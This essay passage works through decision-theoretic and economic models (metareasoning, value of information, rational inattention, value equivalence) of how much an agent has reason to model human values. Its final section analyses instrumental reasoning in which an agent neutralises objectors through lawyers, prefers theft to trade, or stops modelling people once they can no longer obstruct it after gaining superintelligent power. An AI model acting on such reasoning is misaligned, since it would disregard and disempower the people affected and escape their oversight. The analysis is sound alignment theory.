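In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that their computer could determine the treatment well before it finished calculating the probability. It maintained an upper and a lower limit on the probability, and once both limits were on the same side of the threshold, further computing couldn't change the treatment. In a typical case, the gap between the limits halved about every 36 seconds. The full calculation took nearly half an hour because it consisted of 144 smaller problems at about 12 seconds each.

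*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) uses a simple formula to show how strongly the penalty for delay affects the best stopping time. Suppose an answer after t seconds is worth 1 − e^(−kt), which rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1, and each second of delay subtracts c from that value. The agent should stop when one more second would add as much value as it subtracts, which happens when ke^(−kt) = c.

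With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the ideal time is 9.16 seconds. If c doubles to 0.08, the ideal time falls to 2.23 seconds, about a quarter as long. The value left after subtracting c for each second falls even more sharply, from 0.23 to 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, the agent shouldn't start.

Their main question is how an agent should divide its time between metareasoning and solving the problem. An agent that has to predict how a hundred customers will react to a price rise could start with the first customer immediately, or it could first spend a minute sorting the customers into types, which would make the predictions quicker but leave less time for them. If the agent needs one fixed result as soon as possible, it should stop metareasoning when another second of it would save only one second of solving.

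The answer is more complicated when a longer calculation keeps improving the result. Horvitz and Breese work through a case in which planning steadily increases the speed at which the result improves. If the solver makes no progress without a plan, and planning and solving have equal weight in the formula, the agent should spend half its time on each. If the solver already works fairly well without a plan, planning should get a smaller share.

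Deciding how to divide the time also takes time, which raises the regress again. Horvitz and Breese include a fixed allowance for this, which is small because the agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula. This is a reasonable way to end the regress if the agent already knows how quickly its answers usually improve, how much planning helps and how much value it loses with each second of delay. An agent that has solved many similar problems could know all this, but one facing an unfamiliar problem would have to guess.

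### How long an ideal agent computes

Hay and colleagues made the theory more exact by treating thinking as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices. In such a process, the agent is in some state, each action has known probabilities of leading to other states, and each transition brings a reward or a penalty.

In their version, the states are belief states, meaning what the agent believes given the results of all its computations so far. In each state it can carry out another computation, which costs c and leads to a new belief state. It can also stop, in which case it takes the act with the highest expected utility. The agent's rule for choosing between these options has a score of

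E[max μᵢ − cN]

where N is the number of computations it carries out, μᵢ is the expected utility of act i when it stops, and the maximum is over all the acts. The best rule is the one with the highest score. Unlike a meta-greedy policy, it takes account of everything the agent might compute later.

Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The agent could always stop at once, so under the best rule, c times the expected number of computations can't exceed the expected gain from them, and that gain can't exceed the value of perfect information. In the plan example, perfect information is worth 15, so if c is 0.5, an ideal agent will carry out at most 30 computations on average.

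On a particular occasion, the agent might carry out far more computations. In the paper's example, one option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, but each simulation loses it some utility. Its decision to continue depends only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. If the loss per simulation is small enough, the agent should continue as long as this difference is −1, 0 or 1.

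A success followed by a failure returns the agent to exactly the beliefs it started with. Continuing was worthwhile with those beliefs, so it is worthwhile again, and the money already spent makes no difference because the agent can't get it back. This can happen any number of times, although the probability falls quickly with each repetition. A rational agent will therefore sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth.

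In some cases, there is a firm limit on how many simulations are worth running. Suppose one option has a known chance of success λ, and the agent considers every possible success rate for the other equally likely. Under the best rule, the agent never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation as a fraction of the prize. If the known option succeeds half the time and each simulation costs one hundredth of the prize, the limit is 22.

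In the same framework, whether an option is worth investigating depends on the other options. Suppose option 1 pays either 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, and option 2 pays either 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability. The agent can give up 0.2 to learn exactly what one of them pays, and it also has a third option with a known payoff. If the third option is very poor, the agent should investigate option 1. Investigating option 2 would be useless, because even its lower payoff beats option 1's average. If the third option pays 1, the agent should investigate option 2 instead. Similarly, to decide which facts about people are worth modeling, an agent has to consider both the plan those facts concern and what it would do if it abandoned that plan.

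Hay and colleagues applied a version of the theory to Go on a small board. Their program estimated an upper limit on the value of another simulated game, stopped simulating when this fell below a threshold, and saved its unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of games against a program that used a standard method for choosing simulations. In principle, the threshold should be the value of saving a simulation for a later move, but they set it by trial.

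### When a little modeling is worth nothing

Hay and colleagues also prove that whenever a meta-greedy policy would do another computation, the best policy would too. A meta-greedy policy can therefore stop too early, but never too late.

The plan example shows how an agent can stop too early. Plan B is better than plan A only if the chance of an objection is above 37.5 percent, and the agent begins at 30 percent. If a model that is right 55 percent of the time predicts an objection, the chance rises to about 34 percent, and the agent should still choose plan A. The model therefore has no value, even though its predictions are better than chance. It becomes useful only when 36q − 21 is positive, which requires an accuracy q of just over 58 percent.

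Suppose the agent builds its model in stages and can't consult it until it has finished building. The model starts at 50 percent accuracy, no better than a coin toss, and each stage adds five percentage points. The first six stages cost 0.5 each and the last four cost 2.25 each, so an 80 percent accurate model costs 3 and a perfect one costs 12, as before.

| Accuracy | Gross value | Total cost | Value after cost |
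|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 65% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 85% | 9.6 | 5.25 | 4.35 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |

A meta-greedy agent considers only the first stage. That stage has a net value of −0.5 because the resulting model couldn't change the agent's choice, so the agent builds nothing, chooses plan A and expects 76. If it had gone through six stages, it could have expected a net 80.8. Looking two stages ahead wouldn't help either, because two stages still give a net loss of 0.4. The agent has to look at least three stages ahead to see that modeling people is worthwhile.

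Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a model's value. Always guessing that people will accept plan A is right 70 percent of the time, but the agent gains nothing from this guess because it would choose plan A anyway. A model that is right only 65 percent of the time is worth 2.4 before subtracting the resources it uses. It predicts about two thirds of the objections, and each one it predicts gains 50, while a false alarm loses only 30.

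*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Evacuating a city costs 1, failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20, and each city has a 10 percent chance of being badly hit. Without more information, the manager should evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5 percent, which makes the expected costs of the two options equal, so a single simulation is worth nothing. Two reassuring simulations lower it to 3.3 percent, and not evacuating then saves an expected third of a unit. The chance of getting two reassuring results is 85.5 percent, so the pair of simulations is worth about 0.29.

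The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a theorem about this problem in 1984, giving conditions under which the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. If a larger amount is worth something, the value must rise faster than the amount over some range, so returns do not diminish from the start. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) describes the consequences for buyers, who never buy small quantities of information and, as the price falls, go straight from buying none to buying a substantial amount.

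The theorem applies only if a small increase in information changes the agent's beliefs and best act gradually. This holds in the plan example because the agent starts well short of the point where it would switch plans. If it had started exactly at that point, 37.5 percent, any model better than chance would have had some value. The theorem can also apply to agents that adjust their acts continuously, such as a house seller who can name any price to the dollar. A very small piece of gossip has some value to her, but much less than its size would suggest.

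How we measure the amount of information also matters, as Radner and Stiglitz recognized. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and lets the agent choose the most useful information of any given amount. He proves that even the smallest amount then has positive marginal value, and that there are no increasing returns. If an adversary chooses the least useful information instead, small amounts are almost always worthless.

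The 58 percent threshold therefore depends on the model being equally reliable in both cases. Suppose a different model recognizes only one in ten of the groups that will object, but never raises a false alarm. It gives a warning 3 percent of the time, and each warning saves the agent 50, so the model is worth 1.5. If it recognized only one in a hundred of those groups, it would still be worth 0.15. This kind of model has no threshold, because every warning is strong enough to change the agent's choice.

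I think Whitmeyer's result is better news for an agent that can design its own questions than for one that has to use the methods it already has.

An agent of the first kind can look for easily found signs that its present plan would go badly wrong, such as a past lawsuit over something similar, before it tries to improve its general model of the people involved. An agent whose only method improves all its predictions evenly has to complete several stages of computation before it gains anything.

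Increasing returns also affect how an agent should divide its attention. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell consider an agent with a fixed budget for investigating many options that all look the same at first. The agent often does better to ignore some options completely than to divide the budget equally, since a little information about each may not change its choice. Likewise, an agent with twenty possible plans might do better to predict people's reactions to five of them carefully than to all twenty superficially.

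### Learning when to think

The best rule in Hay and colleagues' framework avoids the errors of looking only one step ahead, but an agent can rarely calculate it. The usual method works backward from the last possible computation through every belief state the agent might reach, and the number of these states grows extremely quickly.

The number of belief states grows quickly with the size of the problem. In one of Callaway and colleagues' test problems, an agent plans a route through a branching tree. Each position hides a reward of 1 or −1, and the agent can give up some reward to reveal any of them. For each position, it has either seen a 1, seen a −1 or not looked, so a tree with 7 positions has 3⁷, or 2,187, belief states. With 15 positions there are about 14 million, and with 31 there are about 600 trillion. Callaway and colleagues calculated the best rule for the two smaller trees,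 but not for the larger ones, where it would have taken much longer than six hours.

Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, identify a more basic problem for agents that have to keep planning while the world changes around them, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They prove that deciding optimally when to plan is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, meaning that the extra work does not grow exponentially, but it still takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem. The agent also has to know how its planning would go, and it may not be able to find out without running the planning program to the end, which is the very computation it was deciding whether to do.

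Real agents therefore need approximations. Callaway and colleagues' method starts from two quantities that are usually much easier to estimate than the true value of a computation. The first is the gain from doing this computation and then acting immediately, which a meta-greedy policy uses. The second is the gain from perfect information. Before subtracting the cost of computation, the value of starting to compute and then continuing as well as possible should lie between the two.

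Their program estimates the value as a weighted average of these two quantities and a third, the gain from perfect information about only the facts that the computation concerns. It then subtracts a multiple of the cost of one computation, to allow for later ones. It finds good weights by training on many simulated problems.

The first stage of building the human model shows why this helps. Acting right after that stage gains 0, while perfect information would gain 15. If the agent gives perfect information a weight of 0.3 and subtracts the cost of six stages, it estimates the value at 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. This is well below the true value of 4.8, but it is positive, so the agent starts building.

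In one test, the program chose among two to five options with unknown chances of success. Before choosing, it could pay to simulate any of them. Callaway and colleagues varied the cost of a simulation from 0.0001 to 0.1 of the prize. The average scores, after subtracting simulation costs, were as follows.

| Rule for choosing computations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.6596 |
| Learned weights | 0.6535 |
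| Meta-greedy | 0.60 |
| General-purpose deep learning | 0.58 |
| Always compute as long as possible | 0.20 |

The learned rule achieved 99.1 percent of the best possible score. The meta-greedy policy also did reasonably well, and much better than computing for as long as possible, so in this test stopping too early lowered the score much less than computing to the limit. On the route-planning problem, the learned rule scored 0.392 per step and the meta-greedy policy 0.307, while computing as long as possible lost 1.74.

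Looking one step ahead works best when the cost of computation is high. Callaway and colleagues compared their quantities with the exact value of computation in a simpler test, where the agent only had to decide when to stop thinking and answer a question. When each computation cost 0.001, the gain from perfect information was more important than the gain from a single step. At costs of 0.1 or more, the gain from a single step predicted the exact value perfectly, presumably because the agent would rarely want to take a second step.

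These scores do not include the time the program spent on metareasoning. Callaway and colleagues counted that time in the tornado problem, where the manager has 24 hours and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing which simulation to run took about 1 to 3 milliseconds. They counted it as 3.6 seconds to be safe, which reduced the number of simulations the manager could run by at most one. For every simulation length they tried, the learned rule led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

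They did not count the computation used for training, since the manager could spread it over later storms by reusing the same weights. An agent predicting how people will react to something entirely new has no similar cases to practice on and will have to rely on a rougher rule.

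## The economics of choosing how much detail to learn

The agent in the last section chose among a few models of people, each with a fixed accuracy. Economists usually let a decision-maker choose how precise its knowledge will be, anywhere from a guess to certainty.

George Stigler gave the basic rule in 1961 for a buyer who has to visit or telephone sellers to learn their prices. The buyer should keep asking until the expected saving from one more quote equals the cost of getting it. Suppose half the shops in a town charge $3 for an item and the other half charge $2. A buyer who gets one quote expects to pay $2.50. With two quotes she expects to pay $2.25, with three about $2.13, and each further quote saves half as much as the one before. If a quote takes ten cents' worth of her time, she should get three, because the third saves 12.5 cents and a fourth would save only about 6 cents. If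 she is buying ten of the item, she should get six quotes, because each one saves ten times as much.

The rule works here because each quote saves less than the one before. It would fail for an agent that gains nothing from the first stages of modeling and a lot from later ones. It also lets the buyer decide only how many quotes to get, so she can't ask a friend which shops are cheap.

### Attention at a price

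Rational inattention is the economic theory of how an agent chooses how much to learn when taking in information requires effort, even if the facts themselves are free. Christopher Sims founded it with a 2003 paper. *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), explains that the agent can also choose what kind of signal to receive. It might want an exact figure, a general impression, or a warning that comes only when something is wrong. But an oil prospector who wants to know what is under a field has no such choice and must drill a well, so a simple cost per observation describes that case better.

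The usual measure of how much the agent learns is mutual information, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty:

I = H(before) − E[H(after)], where H = −Σ p ln p

H is the entropy, and the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the possibilities. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of ln 2, so a perfectly reliable answer gives about 0.69 nats of information.

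The house seller, who is deciding whether to hold out for $320,000, can show how this works. Suppose information costs her $10,000 per nat.

| What she learns | Nats | Gross value | Cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip that moves her estimate to 40 or 60 percent | 0.02 | $0 | $201 | −$201 |
| A report that is right four times out of five | 0.19 | $2,000 | $1,927 | $73 |
| A certain answer | 0.69 | $5,000 | $6,931 | −$1,931 |
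| The best signal at this price | 0.15 | $2,097 | $1,519 | $578 |

The best signal is an inquiry designed to catch lukewarm couples. The result is discouraging 29 percent of the time, and the chance that the couple are keen then falls to 9 percent. Otherwise the chance rises only to 67 percent, but that is enough because she was already going to hold out. An agent that can design its own signals never spends effort distinguishing two findings that would lead it to the same act.

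Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that an agent facing this kind of price will choose act i, when the truth is x, with probability

P(i | x) = P(i)e^(U(i,x)/λ) / Σⱼ P(j)e^(U(j,x)/λ)

where λ is the price per nat, U is utility, and P(i) is how often the agent chooses act i overall. The formula makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The seller would hold out against 95 percent of keen couples, where accepting would lose her $20,000, and against 48 percent of lukewarm ones, where holding out loses her $10,000. If the price rose above about $20,800 per nat, she would learn nothing and always hold out.

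Maćkowiak and colleagues apply the formula to an employer judging job applicants. In one example, an applicant is either half a unit better than the employer's alternative or half a unit worse. If the employer expects members of some group to be 0.2 better on average, it treats each of them as if they were a further 0.1 better than they are. Once the expected difference reaches about 0.4 in either direction, the employer hires or rejects without looking at the individual. Economists call this attention discrimination. It can happen even if the employer dislikes nobody, because its belief about the group makes modeling the individual not worth the effort.

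### Several features of what people want

Suppose a supermarket opening in a town cares only about profit. It has to decide how much to discount its goods, how late to stay open and how many deliveries to schedule at night. The most profitable choices depend on how much residents want low prices, late hours and quiet nights.

This example assumes that the three wants are independent and that the supermarket's uncertainty about each follows a bell curve. Its loss from misjudging a want is w times the square of its error, where the weight w depends on how much that error would hurt profits. The average squared error of its first guess is v, the prior variance. If it studies the want until the variance is V, its expected loss falls from wv to wV.

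The entropy of a bell curve with variance V is ½ ln(2πeV), so reducing the variance from v to V takes ½ ln(v/V) nats. At a price of λ per nat, the supermarket wants to minimize

wV + (λ/2) ln(v/V)

Each small unit of variance it removes saves w and costs λ/(2V). The cost rises as V gets smaller, so the supermarket should stop where the two are equal, which is at

V = λ/(2w)

If λ/(2w) is greater than v, even the first reduction costs more than it saves, and the supermarket should keep its first guess. Maćkowiak and colleagues derive the same formula for a manager setting a price. With v = 4 for every want and λ = 2, the results are as follows.

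| What residents want | Weight w | λ/(2w) | Remaining variance | Reduction in expected loss | Cost of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low prices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.39 |
| Late hours | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Quiet nights | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The supermarket doesn't study the wish for quiet nights at all, because reducing that variance from 4 to 3 would save 0.2 and cost 0.29. If information became cheaper and λ fell to 1, the remaining variances would be 0.5, 1 and 2.5, so the supermarket would know more about everything and would start studying the wish for quiet nights.

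The weights come from the supermarket's goal, not from what matters to the residents. Residents may care more about sleeping through the night than about prices and late hours combined, but the weight on sleep would still be 0.2 if tired people buy just as many groceries. If residents gained the power to ban night deliveries, that weight might rise to 0.5. The supermarket would then learn as much about their sleep as about their shopping hours, though it would care no more about their sleep than before.

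The supermarket in this example makes a separate choice about each want. When a single choice depends on several wants, the agent can save effort by learning only how they combine. Suppose the supermarket has to decide only its closing time, which depends on how much residents want late shopping and how much they mind the noise of cars leaving. It would do best to ask residents directly how they weigh one against the other. It could then choose a good closing time with only a vague idea of how strong either want is, but it would be badly prepared for any other decision about noise.

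An agent in this theory can start with inaccurate beliefs, but Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that these do extra harm because they also misdirect its attention. If the supermarket overestimates how well it understands the demand for low prices, putting the variance at 0.9 when it is really 4, it won't do the research that would correct the mistake. Similarly, when what people want changes, an inattentive agent responds too weakly and too late because it still gives weight to its old beliefs.

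To allocate its attention perfectly, the supermarket would have to solve this problem before learning anything, and solving it takes thought. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept this and say the theory describes how agents behave once they have had practice. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at, but a driver who sees the car in front burst a tire probably won't pick out the most useful facts in time.

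### When reasoning looks like a purchase

The economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta approached the matter from the other end. They asked what has to be true of an agent's decisions to stop thinking for us to describe them as weighing a cost against a value. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2018), they answer with a set of axioms, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for choices among gambles. Alaoui and Penta (2021), in a companion note also called *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, list them for an agent that can take up to two steps of reasoning. The ones that separate cost from value are fairly simple:

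- **Scope.** The agent has no wish to think when every act pays the same. Adding an equal bonus to the payoff of every act doesn't change whether it thinks.
- **Cost-independence.** When every act pays the same, the reward needed to get the agent to think doesn't depend on how much the acts pay.
- **Continuity.** If some reward would get the agent to take another step, there is a reward that leaves it exactly indifferent.

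Most of these conditions seem hard to object to. For example, if the house seller's uncle promises her $5,000 whatever she decides, the promise gives her no extra reason to think about the couple. Alaoui and Penta call the conditions for a cost-benefit description "weak and intuitive", and conclude that such a description is justified for a large class of problems.

Under one stronger set of axioms, the value of thinking is the value of information, and the agent behaves as if each step of thought were an observation that it used to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The agent must keep every distinction it drew on the first step when it takes the second. It must also foresee its own later choices, which a meta-greedy policy doesn't do.

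This foresight matters only when the second step is worth taking after some results of the first but not after others. If the agent would never take the second step, looking one step ahead is enough. If it would always take the second step, it can treat the two as a single step that uses the resources of both.

A rule that compares the value of the next step of thinking with its cost doesn't describe some behavior well. Alaoui and Penta's examples are choking under pressure and aversion to thinking or overthinking. A penalty taker who thinks worse because the match depends on the kick seems to violate cost-independence, since the stakes make thinking harder. Someone who expects to lie awake going over a decision long after doing so has stopped being useful may refuse to start.

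An agent can satisfy the axioms by making consistent decisions about thinking, even if it is wrong about what thinking is worth. A supermarket that greatly overrates market research could satisfy all of them, and we could still describe it as stopping its research when the value no longer exceeds the cost.

### Short answers that take a long time to compute

Rational inattention penalizes each nat of information an agent acquires, and there is a good argument for this. If someone has encoded the facts as efficiently as possible, the expected number of symbols the agent has to read is proportional to the mutual information. Mutual information is therefore a sensible measure of the effort needed to read a well-organized report, or to ask somebody who knows the answer a well-chosen question.

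The amount of information in an answer is a worse measure of how hard the answer is to work out. In experiments that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, people judged how many balls of a certain color were on a screen. Telling 49 from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, although each question has two possible answers and so its answer contains at most 0.69 nats of information. Savage's example of a remote digit of π shows the same problem more clearly. To someone who considers all ten digits equally likely, the hundredth digit and the trillionth each contain 2.3 nats, although the trillionth takes far more computation to find.

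*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives an example in which mutual information is no guide to the value of learning something. A safe contains a secret number worth $1 million to whoever learns it. The combination is 40 binary digits long, and there is time to try only 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The chance of opening the safe is roughly one in a million, so trying is worth about 95 cents. If someone reveals the first 20 digits, only 2²⁰ combinations remain, and there is time to try them all. Those 20 digits contain no information about the secret number, but they are worth almost $1 million because they make it possible to open the safe in time.

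A message can also determine the answer to a question and still be of little use. In another of their examples, a player wins 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant sends her the product of two large primes and will tell her the number if she finds the primes. The product determines the primes, but if factoring it takes too much computation for her, the conversation is worth little or nothing.

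In the same way, ten years of a woman's diaries might contain enough information to work out how she would vote on a new bypass, but doing so could take far more computation than asking her.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces the problem to an assumption in Shannon's information theory, the source of the economists' measure. Like Savage's theory, Shannon's assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who can't learn anything more from data by doing computations on it. A limited observer can, and may be unable to predict data that a short program produced, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. The paper proposes replacing Shannon's measure with epiplexity, which measures only the structure that a limited observer could learn.

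A signal can carry little information and still take a great deal of computation to use well. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers an agent that knows exactly how a signal is produced, as an investor might know how a firm prepares its accounts, but has to work out what a particular signal implies. Under an assumption that is standard in computer science but unproved, no method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can pick the best act every time. The exception is when one act is best whatever the truth, in which case the agent has no use for the signal. The result holds even if only two signals are possible, so that the agent can learn at most 0.69 nats. The proof builds a hard logic problem into the process that produces the signal, so any method that always picked the best act would also solve the logic problem.

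Accepting a slightly worse act doesn't necessarily help. In the last section's example, an agent that always chooses plan B gets 70. The best available payoff after any signal is at most 100, so the agent always gets at least 70 percent of it. By Liu's second theorem, no efficient method that avoids randomness can guarantee more than 70 percent for every signal and every way of producing it.

The agent has an easier task if it only needs to do well on average and the number of possible signals is limited. It can then simulate the process many times, count how often each signal appears in each case, and use those counts to choose. Liu also notes that these are worst-case results and that many signals may be easy to interpret. Human behavior has regularities that an agent can exploit. But the results rule out any general conversion from nats to computing time, and they suggest that people could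 deliberately make themselves hard to read.

Suppose the supermarket instead pays for independent interviews about each want and averages the answers. Each interview adds the same amount to 1/V, so the cost is k(1/V − 1/v), where k depends on the price of an interview and how much the answers vary. The best stopping point is then V = √(k/w). With k = 1, the remaining variances are 1, 1.41 and 2.24. The supermarket knows exactly as much about the demand for low prices as before, and it still knows most about the wants with the largest weights. But it now also studies the wish for quiet nights, which it ignored when it paid per nat.

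So the general pattern is more reliable than the formula λ/(2w), and an agent would need to know its real costs before it could decide what to ignore. For people, those costs are hard to determine. *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making* (Schulze, Aka and colleagues, 2025) separates the effort of forming a picture of the problem, choosing a method and carrying out its steps from the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. It adds an entry cost, which can stop people from starting at all, such as when someone never claims a tax exemption because the forms look too daunting. According to Otto (2026), neuroscientists don't agree on where the cost of mental effort comes from. A computer's operations are easier to count, but the number needed can vary enormously between questions.

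If the price per nat, λᵢ, differs between wants, the supermarket should study each want until its variance falls to λᵢ/(2wᵢ). Suppose residents are reluctant to talk about money, and learning how much they care about low prices costs 10 per nat instead of 2. The variance at which the supermarket should stop studying that want rises from 1 to 5, which is above the prior variance of 4. The supermarket would then keep studying late hours but rely on its initial guess about low prices, even though that want matters most to its profits.

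## How much of human values an agent has reason to model

The argument that any capable agent will eventually understand human values thoroughly works only if learning more about them is always worth the effort. Its best-known proponents don't assume this. Bostrom expects agents to want many kinds of information, but not "instrumentally useless forms of cognitive enhancement". For example, a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent, but an agent that never bets has little reason to make them consistent. Bostrom adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. If it can consult a good pollster whenever it likes, it has less reason to develop its own theory of voters.

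In a companion post, *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro estimates how much computation perfect rationality requires. An agent that plans N moves ahead, with A possible acts and S possible observations at each move, needs on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps to find the best act by straightforward calculation. If all three numbers are ten, that is 10²¹ steps. Omohundro concludes that real agents have to approximate, and that they will become more rational as they gain resources.

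We can now state the argument in a form that allows for cost. An agent has reason to improve its human model if

Σ max(0, gᵢ − rᵢ) > b

where b is the one-time cost of gathering the data and building the improvement. For each decision i that the agent expects to face, gᵢ is how much the improvement adds to the gross value of its human model, and rᵢ is the extra cost of running the better model. The maximum is there because the agent can go back to its old model whenever the new one isn't worth running.

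### Changing one number at a time

In the earlier example, plan A yields 100 if people accept it and 20 if they object, and there is a 30 percent chance that they object. Plan B always yields 70. Using a coarse human model, which is right 80 percent of the time, reduces the payoff by 3, and using a perfect one reduces it by 12. The table shows what each model is worth after subtracting that reduction, with one change to the example in each row.

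| What changes | Coarse model | Perfect model | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 3 | Coarse |
| The agent faces ten such decisions | 75 | 138 | Perfect |
| All payoffs are ten times as large | 75 | 138 | Perfect |
| Plan A pays −100 if people object | 3.6 | 9 | Perfect |
| Plan A pays 75 if people object | −3 | −12 | Neither |
| Plan B pays 95 | −3 | −8.5 | Neither |
| The chance of an objection is 2 percent | −3 | −11 | Neither |

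Reuse makes the most difference. The perfect model gains 7.2 more per decision than the coarse one but costs 9 more to obtain, so it is worth more after 1.25 decisions. Over two decisions, it is worth 18 net of cost, compared with 12.6 for the coarse model. Larger stakes have the same effect as reuse, because one decision worth 150 justifies as much modeling effort as ten decisions worth 15 each.

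This calculation counts each model's whole cost only once. Suppose instead that the perfect model's cost of 12 consists of 3 to build it and 9 to run it for each decision, while the coarse model costs 2 to build and 1 to run. After running costs, the perfect model gains 6 per decision and the coarse one gains 6.8. Over ten decisions, the perfect model is therefore worth 57 and the coarse one 66, and the perfect model never catches up. An agent can therefore have good reason to build a detailed human model that it can consult quickly and routinely, but no reason to build one that requires a long simulation each time.

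In the rows where neither model is worth having, people's reactions don't matter, either because the agent has a good alternative that needs nobody's consent or because it is already nearly certain of consent. If plan A yields 75 after an objection, the agent does better with plan A even if people object often and furiously, so a free and perfect account of their feelings would be worth nothing to it.

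In general, if plan A yields x after an objection, a perfect model is worth 0.3(70 − x) for x between 0 and 70. The more an objection hurts the agent, the more it gains from predicting one, but only up to a point, because the agent can also avoid people who might harm it. When x is below zero, an agent without a model chooses plan B, where objectors can't hurt it. A perfect model then helps only by identifying the 70 percent of cases in which plan A would draw no objection, and that is worth 21 however much damage objectors could do.

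An agent may also do better by making people harmless than by understanding them. Suppose it can spend 5 on lawyers, after which an objection would leave plan A worth 75. It then expects 92.5 from plan A, or 87.5 after paying the lawyers, compared with 80.8 if it had used the coarse human model. It should hire the lawyers, and then it has no reason to build the model. Omohundro expects agents to get resources by means that include trade and theft. Theft requires much less knowledge of what people want than trade does, because a thief mainly has to know where the resources are kept.

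Bostrom describes a special case in which an agent would place a very high value on improving its own thinking, because its goals have no natural limit and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. By the table's logic, stakes this large should justify an excellent human model. But if the agent succeeds, people may no longer be able to obstruct it, and the value of predicting their objections falls toward zero. The agent would therefore have the most reason to model people while it still depended on them.

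An agent loses almost nothing by using computation that it doesn't need for anything else. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It might keep checking its count forever, because each check makes success very slightly more likely and it has nothing better to do. This agent might also study humanity in great detail, in case somebody is planning to steal a paperclip. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible could instead use the same computation to design a better factory.

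### Predicting people without knowing what they want

All the numbers in the table depend on whether people will object, not why. An agent might therefore need only a model that predicts people's behavior without representing their values.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, gives an exact account of what such a model may leave out. Programmers commonly train a model to predict everything that will happen next, and only afterward use it to plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should build the model around its later use. Their definition uses a standard calculation for judging a situation s:

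E[r + γv(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, v(s′) is an estimate of how good s′ is, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average depends on the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing acts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same average for every combination of a policy and a function from those sets. The agent can then use the simpler model.

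For example, suppose 70 percent of people will accept plan A, 20 percent will object on principle and 10 percent will object because they lose money. The plan is worth 100 if a person accepts it and 20 if they object for either reason. A model that estimates the two groups of objectors at 5 and 25 percent is badly wrong about people's motives, but it gives the plan the same expected value, 76, as an accurate model.

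Now suppose the agent can also pay compensation. This raises plan A's worth to 60 with people who object over money and leaves it unchanged with people who object on principle. The plan's true worth is now 80, but the inaccurate model gives 86, so an agent using that model would wrongly prefer plan A to an alternative worth 83. The new option has made people's motives relevant to the agent's decision.

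Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of models that will do. If the agent might use any policy and any value function, only a perfect model of its environment will do. They also give an upper limit on how many of a model's numbers remain free. With 10 possible situations and 3 acts, a model needs 270 independent numbers to specify how likely each act is to lead from one situation to another. If the agent may choose any act, and its planning uses k independent value functions, at most 300 − 30k of those numbers are still free. With two value functions the limit is 240, and with ten it is zero.

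In their experiments, Grimm and colleagues limited the complexity of models and compared those trained for value equivalence with those trained to predict what happens next. The tasks included finding a way through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better performance, especially when the limit was severe. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) repeats the criticism that the usual methods may model aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

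These were small tasks with no people in them, but the mathematics applies to any part of an agent's environment. An agent with a narrow and stable routine could use a model of people that is wrong about nearly everything they care about, and it would have no reason to correct that model until its routine changed.

### When preferences are worth knowing

A supermarket owner who has sold groceries in a town for ten years can probably predict next week's sales from past records without knowing why people buy what they do. If the owner wants to open a cinema, those records won't help much. It would be more useful to know what residents want from an evening out.

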